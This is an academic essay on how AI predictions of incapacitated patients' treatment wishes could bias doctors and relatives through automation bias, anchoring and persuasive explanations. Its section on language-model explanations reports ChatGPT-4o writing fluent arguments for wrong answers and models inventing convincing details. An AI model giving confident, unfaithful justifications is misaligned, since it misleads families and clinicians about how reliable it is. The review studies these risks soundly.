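A doctor who agrees with a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake without it. To measure the recommendation's effect, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had thirteen Spanish family physicians hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant on screen and some without. In the consultations without it, the assistant still ran in the background, and the researchers recorded what it would have suggested. When its leading suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong answer 55.8 percent of the time if they could see it and 38.8 percent of the time if they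 could not.

Going by the point estimates, more than two-thirds of the agreement with wrong suggestions would have happened anyway. The remaining 17 percentage points look like influence, but the study was too small to rule out chance (P = 0.09). The assistant also clearly helped physicians, who had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 percent of consultations with it and 62.3 percent without it. However, the cases were deliberately hard, the physicians working alone could not look anything up, and at least one author was affiliated with the company that sells the assistant.

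### When the advice helps or goes unused

Large trials in real clinics have found benefits that small experiments with planted errors cannot measure. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomized nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the usual-reading group, and had 44 percent less reading work. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI, so the extra detections do not seem to have come with extra misses. In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients, software that highlighted suspicious growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4 to 54.8 percent.

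Doctors can also get too little out of good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomized 50 physicians to work through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. Sánchez reports median scores of 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck with their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions. Nobody tested these explanations, but under any of them the physicians gained little from a more accurate source.

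*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports another null result, from a trial in real consultations. To check whether physicians were copying the chatbot, PreA, researchers trained a classifier to distinguish notes by physicians in the chatbot group from notes by the others. The classifier did little better than chance, and diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly between the groups. These results suggest that physicians did not copy PreA wholesale, but comparing the notes as a whole could easily miss the cases that matter here, in which a few physicians accepted a wrong suggestion.

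Sánchez hypothesizes that the results are mixed because some AI output is easier to check than others. AI has helped most where it points to a spot in an image that the doctor can easily check. A diagnosis in fluent prose is harder to check, because doing so takes much the same reasoning as reaching a diagnosis independently. This hypothesis fits the attentional account, in which the effort of checking drives the bias.

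### What experience, training and workload change

Experience only partly protected radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, since the most experienced still erred on more than half of the cases where the advice was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also suggests that juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. Experienced pilots, however, have sometimes made more omission errors than less experienced ones. Experience seems to help when it gives people an independent answer to compare with the advice, but it may hurt when it has mainly taught them that the system doesn't need checking.

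The evidence on whether training reduces automation bias is limited. Training reduced only commission errors among Skitka's participants. Every physician in the Pakistani trial had completed the 20-hour course, but those who received the planted errors still did worse than those who did not. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the training helped.

In the attentional account, workload matters because competing tasks draw attention away from the automation. None of the clinical experiments above randomized doctors to lighter or heavier workloads. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, which put them under some time pressure, but both groups had the same limit. A doctor covering an intensive care unit at night has less time and more interruptions, so it is reasonable to expect her to check less, although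 the size of the effect in medicine is still a guess.

### From diagnoses to wishes

Doctors train for years to make diagnoses, and someone can usually check whether a diagnosis is right. But training and experience in intensive care don't teach doctors what a particular patient would want, and no scan can show whether Ms. P would accept dialysis. Her doctor may have met her only after she lost consciousness.

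Both facts could make clinicians rely more on a prediction. The review of medical education reports that people defer more as advice becomes harder to verify. A radiologist can notice that a wrong category doesn't fit the image, but a doctor with no view of her own about Ms. P's wishes has no such way to notice that "80 percent" is wrong. She is in the same position as the inexperienced radiologist, and seniority won't change that. Some reliance on the prediction would be sensible, because a predictor like the Swiss prototype is probably more accurate than a doctor who is guessing.

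Deferring to the prediction would do harm if the doctor then stopped asking the patient's children, who know far more than she does. For clinicians, errors of omission may therefore be more dangerous than errors of commission. A doctor who thinks she already knows how the conversation with the family will end has a shorter one, without overruling anyone, and the daughter never mentions what her mother said last spring. Because the family can still object at the meeting, everyone present may feel that the family had its say.

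There are also reasons to expect more scepticism. Many doctors may accept that software can read an X-ray but doubt that it can predict what a stranger would want. A probability makes uncertainty explicit, which a BI-RADS category does not. And physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues benefited very little from a model that outscored them in their own field. Ignoring a prediction can also do harm. If a patient has no family and left no directive, a doctor who dismisses the prediction has to rely on her own guess or on the patient's best interests.

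Clinicians would not learn to avoid either mistake, because they would rarely see the predictor proved wrong. Even visible failures can go unnoticed for a long time. Sánchez recounts the case of the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before any independent evaluation. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis episodes, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they could not see the pattern.

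The rate of planted errors in the experiments, 12 cases out of 40 or 30 percent, is realistic for preference prediction. Sánchez rightly objects that no mammography system in use is wrong that often, but the Swiss prototype was wrong about 29 percent of the time. The experiments also began with ten correct suggestions, and this does not carry over, since no one could show clinicians ten confirmed successes with incapacitated patients. Clinicians would have to judge the predictor's reliability from a published accuracy figure or from the fact that their hospital had bought it.

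The remedy from the follow-up trial would not transfer easily either. Three language models can rate a diagnostic recommendation because they were all trained on a great deal of medical text, but they have no information about Ms. P beyond what someone gives them. If all three rated the prediction highly, the green light would mean that similar models draw similar conclusions from the same old Facebook posts. A doctor could reasonably mistake this for confirmation.

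A bias like the one Jabbour and colleagues built into their models would also be harder to recognize in a PPP. A model that diagnoses pneumonia in every 80-year-old patient is plainly defective, and a careful clinician might catch the error by looking at the lungs. But a PPP is supposed to use age, so if it overstated how often old people refuse treatment, its prediction for an 85-year-old man would still look plausible, particularly to a doctor who already believed the same thing.

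Researchers could test much of this by asking competent volunteers what treatment they would want. They would then give clinicians a case description, a chance to question a relative, and either a correct prediction, an incorrect one or none. If they recorded a hidden prediction for the clinicians who saw none, as Cusacovich and colleagues did with diagnoses, they could distinguish the prediction's influence from errors clinicians would make anyway. They should also count the questions clinicians ask the relative, because a clinician's final answer alone would not show whether she had cut the conversation short.

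### What German physicians expect

The closest evidence so far on clinicians and preference prediction is a survey of 200 anesthesiologists and 200 internists in Germany, specialists who often treat patients unable to decide for themselves. Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024) report it in *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*. The physicians read a short description of a future hospital program that predicts patients' preferences from their records, for use when there is no valid advance directive and the patient's wishes are largely unknown. They then rated statements and wrote about the program's opportunities and risks.

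Most physicians were hesitant about using such a program but did not reject the idea outright. More than 70 percent fully agreed that they would want to be able to retrace how the program reached its result. In the written answers, 146 physicians worried that it would dehumanize the decision. Another concern, raised by 55, was that physicians, especially inexperienced ones, would rely on it too much, and 46 worried that it would be wrong. One feared that a doctor using it "ceases to think for themselves" and no longer engages with the patient's individual situation. Only three of the 394 who answered saw no new risks.

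The 55 physicians raised automation bias unprompted, and more may worry about it, because people rarely write down every concern in a free-text box. Their focus on inexperienced colleagues is only partly right, because the very experienced radiologists were also susceptible.

Speed was the most common hope in the survey, with 122 mentions. One physician valued having a prediction available in borderline situations when there was no time for an ethics consultation or a discussion among colleagues. That may be a real benefit in an emergency. In ordinary cases, however, the consultation and discussion are how a team would discover that a prediction was wrong, so skipping them to save time would mean less checking. Another respondent described an ethics case review as a chance for the team and the relatives to pause and ask whether the treatment is good and whether the patient even wants it.

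None of this shows how these physicians would behave. Benzinger and colleagues recruited them online from a panel of a medical website, so they were probably more at ease with technology than most, and described the program without showing them a prediction about any patient. Stated caution also predicts behavior poorly. The physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning to be critical of language models, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. In the German survey, physicians who found ethically difficult cases more stressful were slightly more favorable to the program. The correlation was tiny (0.10), but it suggests that doctors' reservations might be weakest in the cases where they most want someone else to supply the answer.

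## How a prediction could anchor family members

Ms. P's doctor might accept a prediction because she has no view about what Ms. P would want. Ms. P's daughter has a view, so she is less likely to copy the number outright, but a figure such as "80 percent likely to want dialysis" could still anchor her view.

### How a number pulls an estimate

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. Those who had seen a larger number gave higher estimates, although the number was irrelevant to the question. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number and adjust too little.

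A later explanation attributes anchoring to what people remember. In *Sadness and susceptibility to judgmental bias*, Bodenhausen, Gabriel and Lineberger (2000) write that a person who sees a starting value first tests whether it is the right answer. People usually test an idea by looking for evidence in its favor, so information that fits the value comes to mind more easily afterwards.

The two explanations imply different things for the daughter. If she adjusts from the number, she starts at 80, takes something off because her mother disliked hospitals, and stops at 65 when she should have gone on to 50. If she tests the number, she asks whether 80 could be right and remembers the hip operation her mother agreed to and the wedding she wanted to live to see. She doesn't think of what her mother once said about a neighbor on dialysis. She can then give the doctor true and specific reasons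 for her estimate, and neither of them has any cause to suspect that it came from the number.

Anchoring is hard to prevent. *What have I just done?*, a paper on how people judge their own recent behavior, notes that it seems to occur even when experimenters forewarn people or offer them incentives for accuracy. But in two studies reported in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) reduced anchoring by having people think of reasons why the number might be wrong. Telling the daughter not to let the prediction sway her would therefore probably do little. Asking her why her mother might refuse could do more, because it would prompt her to recall memories she had passed over.

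*Anchoring effect*, a review chapter, reports anchoring in general knowledge questions, house price estimates, legal judgments and estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war. Few of the people in these experiments cared much about the answer or knew much about the subject. The daughter has decades of memories to draw on, so her judgment may well shift less than theirs did. But knowledge does not fully protect against anchoring, since anchors have shifted people's predictions of how many anagrams they themselves could solve, and most people know themselves better than they know a parent.

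A daughter's grief might make her more prone to anchoring. Bodenhausen and colleagues reasoned that sad people should be more susceptible to it, even if sadness makes them think more carefully. If the bias arises from searching one's memory for reasons why the number is right, searching longer doesn't protect against it. A daughter who lies awake going over the prediction may end up more convinced of it.

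Because a prediction carries some evidence, anchoring is only the part of the daughter's shift toward it that would have happened even if the number had been worthless. Nobody could measure that part in a single family meeting, but an experimenter could by showing some relatives a number they know is random.

### The anchor relatives already have

The daughter's judgment is not neutral even before she sees the prediction. In 1986 Harry Davis, Stephen Hoch and Easton Ragsdale proposed that spouses also predict each other's preferences by anchoring and adjustment. In their account, a husband starts from what he likes and then adjusts for how he thinks his wife differs. When couples predicted each other's reactions to new product ideas, the predictions correlated only weakly with the real answers (0.27, where 1 would be perfect). A year later Hoch reported a higher correlation, 0.51, for spouses'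 predictions of attitudes, interests and purchases.

The same thing happens with life support, where psychologists call it projection. *Projection in surrogate decisions about life-sustaining medical treatments* (Fagerlin, 2001) reports two studies, one of 60 college students paired with a parent and the other of 361 elderly outpatients and their chosen surrogates. The surrogates predicted what the other person would want in hypothetical end-of-life scenarios and said what they would want for themselves. Their predictions resembled their own wishes more closely than the other person's. Most of the wrong predictions came from surrogates who mistakenly assumed that the other person shared their preference.

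Projection can be reasonable. Suppose a mother and daughter would make the same choice in 65 scenarios out of 100. If the daughter always answers with her own preference, she is right 65 times, and all 35 of her errors come from projection. If she always assumed that her mother wanted the opposite, she would be right only 35 times. Fagerlin likewise found that projecting produced correct predictions more often than assuming a difference did. So a surrogate who knows little about the patient's wishes does reasonably well by relying on her own. The harm comes when she keeps doing so despite having better information about what the patient wants.

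*Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions* (Marks and Arkes, 2008) looked only at surrogates who had guessed wrong about what seriously ill hospital patients wanted. Of 144 wrong guesses about resuscitation, 62.5 percent matched what the surrogate wanted for the patient. Of 294 wrong guesses about whether the patient preferred extending life or relieving pain, 88.4 percent did. Each question had two possible answers, so about half of the wrong guesses might match the surrogate's wishes by chance. Against that rough benchmark, the tendency for wrong guesses to match the surrogate's wishes was modest for resuscitation and strong for the other choice.

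These were wishes for the patient, which can differ from what surrogates would want for themselves. A son who would refuse dialysis in his mother's place may still want her to have it because he is not ready to lose her. A prediction that she would refuse contradicts his hopes as well as his guess about what she would want. Showing him that he and his mother are different people would not change those hopes.

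In the interviews reported in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, people overwhelmingly said their partner's wishes guided them. When they were unsure, they drew on past experiences and decided the way they would for themselves. Rid and Wendler would consult a PPP when relatives are unsure, so a prediction would tend to reach them when their own preferences already influence their guesses most.

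A made-up example shows how the two anchors could interact. Suppose that everything the daughter knows about her mother supports a 60 percent chance that her mother would want dialysis. The daughter puts her own chance of wanting it at 20 percent, gives both figures equal weight, and estimates 40 percent. She then sees a prediction of 80 percent and moves halfway toward it, to 60. That is the figure her knowledge supported, and she would have reached it even if the 80 had come from another patient's record by mistake. Her brother knows the same things about their mother but puts his own chance of wanting dialysis at 90 percent. Using the same method, he starts at 75, sees the 80, and ends near 78, slightly further from 60 and probably more confident.

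The prediction has corrected one child's projection and reinforced the other's. To tell which is happening in a real family, a clinician would need to know what each relative would want for themselves, and clinicians seldom ask. A relative's agreement with the prediction is least reassuring when the relative would want the same treatment.

A prediction that changes what the daughter believes may not change what she decides. According to *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, earlier experiments found that people expect others to take about the same risks as they would themselves, yet take fewer risks when choosing for someone else. Surrogates also lean toward the option most likely to preserve the patient's life. But their own predictions of what the other person wanted did influence their choices, beyond the influence of what they would have chosen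 for themselves. An algorithm's prediction would therefore affect one of several influences on the decision, and a daughter could accept that her mother would probably refuse dialysis and still ask the doctors to start it.

Relatives may also ignore the prediction. *Why it is so hard to predict our partner's product preferences* reports that familiarity could even reduce accuracy. Participants took in the information they were given about their partner's attitudes to specific products but did not use it when predicting. That information was about the actual person, so it was better evidence than a forecast from strangers' answers would be. If people neglect it when predicting a partner's taste in products, they might also neglect an algorithm's prediction about dialysis, although a hospital's prediction is harder to overlook.

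### How relatives hear a doctor's percentage

In intensive care, doctors already give relatives numerical estimates of a patient's chance of survival. Lucas Zier and colleagues asked 80 surrogates of critically ill patients to mark on a probability scale what they thought 16 prognostic statements meant. The surrogates understood "90 percent chance of surviving" as 90 percent. But their median interpretation of "5 percent chance of surviving" was 15 percent, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 5 to 40 percent.

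Some of these surrogates doubted that any physician could predict survival. MDedge's *Surrogates' Emotions Influence Decisions Made for Critically Ill* reports that Zier and colleagues argued such doubt should make some interpretations too hopeful and others too pessimistic, but the answers were systematically too hopeful. In interviews, surrogates described a need to express optimism and mentioned qualities in the patient that the physician did not know about.

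White, Ernecoff and colleagues (2016), in *Prevalence of and Factors Related to Discordance About Prognosis*, studied real decisions in four intensive care units in San Francisco. On the fifth day of mechanical ventilation, the physician estimated the patient's chance of surviving the hospital stay. Within an hour, and without seeing the physician's answer, the surrogate made their own estimate and guessed the physician's. The study covered 229 surrogates of 174 patients.

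In 53 percent of cases, the two estimates differed by at least 20 points. Surrogates were more optimistic than physicians in 43 percent of all cases and more pessimistic in 10 percent. Of the 110 disagreements with complete data, 103 involved some misunderstanding of what the physician thought, judging by the extra question about the physician's view. In 72 of the 110, the surrogate's own estimate also differed from the one she attributed to the physician, so she knew or suspected that she disagreed. Both counts are on the high side, because White and colleagues counted a difference of any size. A fifth of the surrogates also reported no conversation about prognosis by that day, so they had no physician's estimate to misunderstand.

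Among the 71 interviewed surrogates who were more hopeful than the physician, 34 wanted to keep up hope for the patient's sake or their own, 24 thought the patient had strengths the physician didn't know about, and 19 cited religious belief. One explained, "I know him personally. The doctors don't know him personally." On survival this confidence was mostly misplaced. The physicians' estimates distinguished survivors from those who died better than the surrogates' estimates did, with C statistics of 0.83 and 0.74. (A C statistic is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen patient who died; 0.5 is chance.)

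Knowing the patient is a much stronger reason to doubt a predicted preference than a survival estimate. People who know a man well can judge quite a lot about whether he would accept a tracheostomy, but little about whether his lungs will recover. A daughter who discounts a survival estimate because she knows her mother is usually making a mistake, but she may be right to discount a predicted preference for the same reason. A clinician who has watched many families misjudge survival could easily treat both as denial.

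These studies suggest that relatives are unlikely to simply defer to a prediction, though neither measured how much anyone's view changed after hearing a figure. Relatives may also accept some predictions more readily than others, since the surrogates in Zier's study took good news literally and softened bad news. If they treated predicted preferences the same way, they would accept "80 percent likely to want dialysis" as stated but interpret "20 percent" as closer to an even chance. A predictor that erred equally often in both directions would then push families toward treatment overall. Some relatives might show the opposite bias, because a prediction that the patient would refuse treatment could come as a relief.

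In a later multicenter study, White found that optimism among surrogates was common and was associated with longer life support for dying patients. A family that softens an unwelcome prediction might therefore prolong treatment that the patient would have declined. Optimism may not have caused the longer treatment, however, since families who want to continue treatment also have reasons to stay hopeful.

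How clinicians phrase a prediction would matter too. *Effect of Intensivist Communication in a Simulated Setting on Interpretation of Prognosis* reports a randomized trial with 302 relatives of people who had chronic lung disease and were on long-term oxygen. They watched videos in which an intensive care doctor who expected a patient to die was asked what was most likely to happen. Relatives thought the doctor was more optimistic when the doctor answered indirectly or changed the subject than when the doctor answered directly. A clinician who, out of kindness, heavily qualifies a prediction that the patient would refuse treatment might likewise leave the family thinking that the prediction was inconclusive.

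A preference prediction can also be misread in more ways than a survival estimate. A tired relative could take "80 percent likely to want dialysis" to mean that dialysis has an 80 percent chance of working, or that her mother felt 80 percent sure, and might not realize her mistake. In a 2025 survey, *Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Life-Sustaining Treatment Communication*, 87.7 percent of 325 surrogates rated their understanding as good or excellent, while 76.4 percent of 351 physicians rated surrogates' understanding as fair or worse. The survey did not test what the surrogates had understood, so the physicians may have been too harsh.

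*Shared Decision-Making Communication and Prognostic Misunderstanding in the ICU*, a cohort study of 137 family meetings, found that overall, surrogates did not misunderstand the prognosis significantly less after meetings that came closer to the ideal of shared decision-making. Surrogates who had seriously misunderstood it beforehand did. If the same holds for predictions of what a patient would want, a good meeting could help the most confused relatives while leaving smaller misreadings in place.

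### When the prediction becomes the plan

A relative who dismisses a predicted percentage may still accept a plan based on it. In 2013 Scott Halpern, George Loewenstein and colleagues tested how preselected options affect choices in advance directives. They gave seriously ill patients a form with comfort care already ticked, a form with life-extending care already ticked, or a blank form. The ticked option influenced which goals patients chose, even though they could change it.

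*Structuring healthcare advance directives* describes a similar experiment with 179 cancer patients in China. Patients were least likely to accept life-support treatments such as resuscitation, mechanical ventilation and dialysis when the form started from comfort care, and most likely to accept them when it started from extending life. Changing the order of the options affected only the answers about two forms of palliative care.

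The people in both experiments were patients choosing for themselves, so the results do not directly show how surrogates would respond to a soft default, a starting plan that is followed unless the surrogate objects. Surrogates know less about the patient's wishes than the patient does, which might make a ready-made plan more attractive to them. But their tendency to preserve life suggests that they would resist a default of withholding dialysis more than a default of starting it. Following a default based on a prediction could also be partly reasonable, because the prediction contains information about the patient, whereas the ticked boxes contained none about the person filling in the form.

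If a tick on a form can change what seriously ill people say they want, as these experiments suggest, their answers on a PPP survey may also depend on how the survey words its questions. The "80 percent" that the daughter sees might have been 70 if the researchers had described dialysis differently, and neither she nor anyone else at the meeting has a way of knowing that.

### Trusting and distrusting algorithms

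The experiments on prognosis and defaults involved doctors and paper forms. It is unclear whether relatives would treat a computer's advice differently, because well-known experiments have had conflicting results. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that laypeople gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The tasks included estimating a person's weight and forecasting how attracted one person would be to another. This preference shrank when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. In 2019 Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge attributed people's reluctance to accept medical care from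 AI to a belief that it would overlook what was unique about them.

The results are easier to reconcile when we consider what the alternative to the algorithm was and whether people had seen the algorithm fail. Seeing an algorithm make mistakes put off Dietvorst's participants, but families would almost never see a preference predictor proved wrong. A daughter might still lose confidence in the predictor if she spotted an error in its inputs, such as a record listing her mother as a churchgoer when she had left the church thirty years ago. That would be a sensible reason to trust the prediction less, although a minor error might not change it much.

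Algorithm appreciation faded in experiments by Logg and colleagues when people weighed the algorithm against their own judgment, as relatives who know the patient well would do. A son-in-law who met Ms. P twice a year knows less about her and would probably give the prediction more weight. If he also speaks most confidently at the meeting, the daughter could hear the prediction a second time as his opinion.

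Longoni's finding suggests that relatives would resist a PPP more than a P4, which would draw on the patient's own writing. A P4 could therefore anchor them more strongly, even if nobody had shown it to be more accurate.

All three sets of experiments predate the public's experience with chatbots. People who now consult a language model about their own symptoms may accept its prediction of what their mother would want more readily than participants did in 2015 or 2019, or they may be warier because they have seen it make mistakes.

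### What experienced surrogates told interviewers

The surrogates in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* had all made at least one medical decision for an incapacitated adult in the previous three years. In interviews that mostly lasted 90 minutes to two hours, they heard a description of the PPP and discussed its advantages and disadvantages. Twenty-one supported it, ten strongly and eleven moderately, on the condition that it made surrogates' predictions more accurate. The abstract attributes all five refusals to surrogates who decided by the patient's best interests, but the results section gives that reason for only two. Another surrogate doubted the quality of the information the tool would use, and one feared that the algorithm would discriminate.

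Several supporters said they would begin with the prediction and then keep thinking. A woman who had long made decisions for her husband called it "a starting point" and a road map that would spare her from facing a blank sheet of paper. Another said it would give her something to work from while she looked for other facts. These are sensible uses. Surrogates often do not know what question they are supposed to answer, and one interviewee thought people might learn from the tool that their task is to work out what the patient would want.

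But a starting point is also an anchor. As in Tversky and Kahneman's account, the woman with the blank sheet would begin at the number and adjust from it, and she would see it before she had gathered the memories to compare it with. A list of questions about her husband's values would also give her somewhere to begin, without a number.

Other surrogates thought the tool would suit someone else. One man, who had decided for his wife after her stroke, called it a "good crutch" for people who had never discussed the patient's wishes, but felt that he understood what his wife would want. If relatives could choose whether to see a prediction, those who did would mainly be the unsure, who have the most to gain from evidence but are the least able to resist a wrong prediction. Confident relatives would go without, although some of them would be mistaken. The researchers cite two studies in which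 earlier conversations did not improve surrogates' predictions, whereas in the 1994 study such conversations helped a good deal.

Rid and Wendler recognized that offering the prediction to surrogates who are already confident could unsettle them. A widower who made the choice his wife would have wanted might spend years wondering whether the computer had been right.

Twenty-four of the 26 thought the surrogate should decide whether to use a PPP, because the person who bears the responsibility should also have the authority. Some feared that a compulsory tool would take the decision away from families. Earlier research, however, found that most patients prefer the method that predicts their wishes more accurately, even if it is harder on their families. Letting surrogates decide whether to use the tool also doesn't protect them against anchoring, since a surrogate who chooses to look at the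 prediction cannot control how much it affects her memories.

Interviews about an imagined tool cannot show how strong that effect would be. None of the surrogates saw a prediction about their own relative. Those who said they would treat it as one piece of information were describing their intentions, but anchoring happens largely without people noticing. White and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own interviews, which could reveal only the beliefs that surrogates were aware of and willing to share. Three of the 26 surrogates asked about the PPP changed their level of support for it during the interview, so their opinions were not entirely firm either. The sample was also small and urban, and clinicians selected the participants.

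The interviewers did take precautions against participants influencing one another. When they spoke to two or three people together, they had each person write down ratings before hearing the others. A family meeting doesn't include this step unless someone adds it.

No published experiment appears to have given surrogates a prediction of their relative's preference and measured what they did with it. The study by Sim and colleagues comes closest, but its participants were judging predictions about themselves.

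Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run with healthy couples. One partner would answer questions about dialysis and resuscitation in private. The other would first say what he would want for himself, then see a prediction for his partner that the researchers had randomly raised or lowered, and then estimate her answers. A second group would see no prediction, and a third would see a number they knew came from a stranger's file. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the guesser's own wishes, and the third group's results would show how far a number shifts estimates even when it is not evidence about the partner.

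## Explanations written by language models

A PPP would give Ms. P's daughter a number, while a P4 could give her a paragraph such as "She would probably accept dialysis. She has always wanted more time with her grandchildren, and she was glad she went through with her hip operation." The paragraph includes reasons and has a confident tone. The daughter could ask follow-up questions, and the answers might use phrases she recognizes as her mother's. All of this could make the prediction more convincing without making it more accurate.

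### Where the reasons come from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by estimating what is likely to come next. Once it has written that Ms. P would accept dialysis, it tends to continue with words that suit that claim. The next sentence may mention her grandchildren because people who want treatment often mention theirs. Something else, such as the cheerful tone of her old Facebook posts, could have led the model to write "accept".

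Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, treat a model's explanation as an argument for its answer, which may not reflect how the model reached that answer. For example, to prepare their experiment, they asked ChatGPT-4o why the correct answer to each of 12 factual questions was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. It produced a paragraph every time, and these paragraphs resembled its responses when they simply asked the question. Only three of the 12 paragraphs for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the model wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million out of 430 million.

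A good argument counts as evidence only if it would have been hard for the model to write one for the opposite answer. ChatGPT evidently had little difficulty doing so. If Ms. P's P4 had predicted that she would refuse dialysis, it could have written an equally fluent argument from her independence and her dislike of hospitals.

A fact mentioned in the explanation can be evidence whether or not it influenced the prediction. If Ms. P did write to a friend that she was glad about the hip operation, that message bears on the decision. Earp and colleagues rely on this point when they defend the P4. They imagine a P4 whose stated reason is an email from June 1990, in which a patient called John told a friend he would never want to be kept alive in the state the friend's father was in after a stroke. Relatives could weigh that email against everything else they know about John.

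They could do so only if the email exists. A fine-tuned model cannot look up its training texts, and language models sometimes invent convincing details, so someone would have to find the email, and they could then rely on the email itself. The explanation would also be selective, since a paragraph written to support "accept" would probably leave out what Ms. P said about her neighbor on dialysis. An anchor already steers the daughter toward memories that fit it, and an explanation would give her more reasons for the same choice.

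### Experiments with and without explanations

Many researchers hoped that explanations would help people catch an AI's mistakes, because a wrong answer should come with a weak reason. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this in studies with 1,626 people. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and others answered the law school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalyzed. The team chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that copying it would not be the best strategy.

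On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI was right 84 percent of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 percent. Those who also saw the words that had most influenced the AI reached 88 percent, so the explanation did not measurably improve accuracy. It made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether right or wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. For the law school questions, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for every option, including the wrong ones. A reader could therefore see a competent argument for a wrong answer, as a family using a P4 might.

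For the book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy by 5 percent on the items the AI got wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious mistakes taught them to rely on it less. A daughter who knows her mother well might also spot an AI's mistakes about what her mother would want, but she would never learn whether she had been right, whereas the readers learned this after every review.

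Kim and colleagues ran a similar test using text written by a language model. Each of their 308 American participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right on half of them. Theta sometimes gave only an answer and sometimes added an explanation, clickable sources, or both.

| What Theta gave | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Wanted to ask a follow-up question when Theta was wrong |
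|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 65.3% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 27.6% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 47.1% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 25.6% |

When Theta gave only an answer, participants agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones, because the wrong answers tended to match what they already believed. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of people answered correctly in a pilot. A family could also agree more readily with a P4 that repeated their own mistaken assumption.

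Explanations raised agreement with Theta's answers whether they were right or wrong, but more when they were right, so overall accuracy improved slightly, from about 44 to 48 percent. The gain would probably be larger with an AI that was right more than half the time, and a family that tended to ignore a good predictor might benefit from reading its reasons.

The explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the justification for right answers at 5.52 and for wrong answers at 5.51. Their confidence in their own final answers rose by about half a point or more in both cases. Kim and colleagues review earlier research that fits these results, showing that people prefer longer and more detailed explanations. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers, so this preference may be one reason chatbots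 explain so much.

The drop in follow-up questions may matter most for Ms. P. When Theta was wrong and gave only an answer, about two-thirds of participants wanted to ask something more, but with an explanation only about a quarter did. If relatives and clinicians react the same way, explanations could prevent conversations that a percentage alone would have prompted. A doctor who reads only "80 percent" might wonder why and phone the daughter, but she would have less reason to call if the explanation were already there.

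Sources had a better effect, although participants clicked on them only about a quarter of the time. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or there was none. But readers would see fewer of these warning signs with a newer model that contradicts itself less often, even when its answer was wrong.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the effort of doing the task themselves and the risk of accepting the answer unchecked, so an explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. On easy mazes, people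 accepted wrong answers about equally often with and without an explanation. On harder mazes, people given an explanation accepted fewer wrong answers. Overreliance also fell when the explanation was easier to understand and when a correct answer earned more money.

Explanations work unusually well for mazes because anyone can check whether a suggested route runs into a wall. Ms. P's daughter can check "She told a friend in March that she was glad about the operation" if somebody shows her the message. To check "She values time with her family, so she would accept dialysis," she has to weigh her mother's love of family against her mother's other values, which is the judgment she was already trying to make. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' terms, this explanation saves her no effort, so she has little reason to use it to check the prediction. She has far more at stake than anyone in a maze experiment,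 but her motivation helps only if she has some way of finding the right answer.

In all of these experiments the AI's output was fixed, but a daughter using a P4 could keep asking it to explain. Studies of how well chatbots persuade people in conversation usually measure changes in attitude, or sometimes donations to charity. Those measures don't show how much a conversation would sway someone who is deciding for her mother and can argue from her own memories of her.

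### Personal evidence and plausible filler

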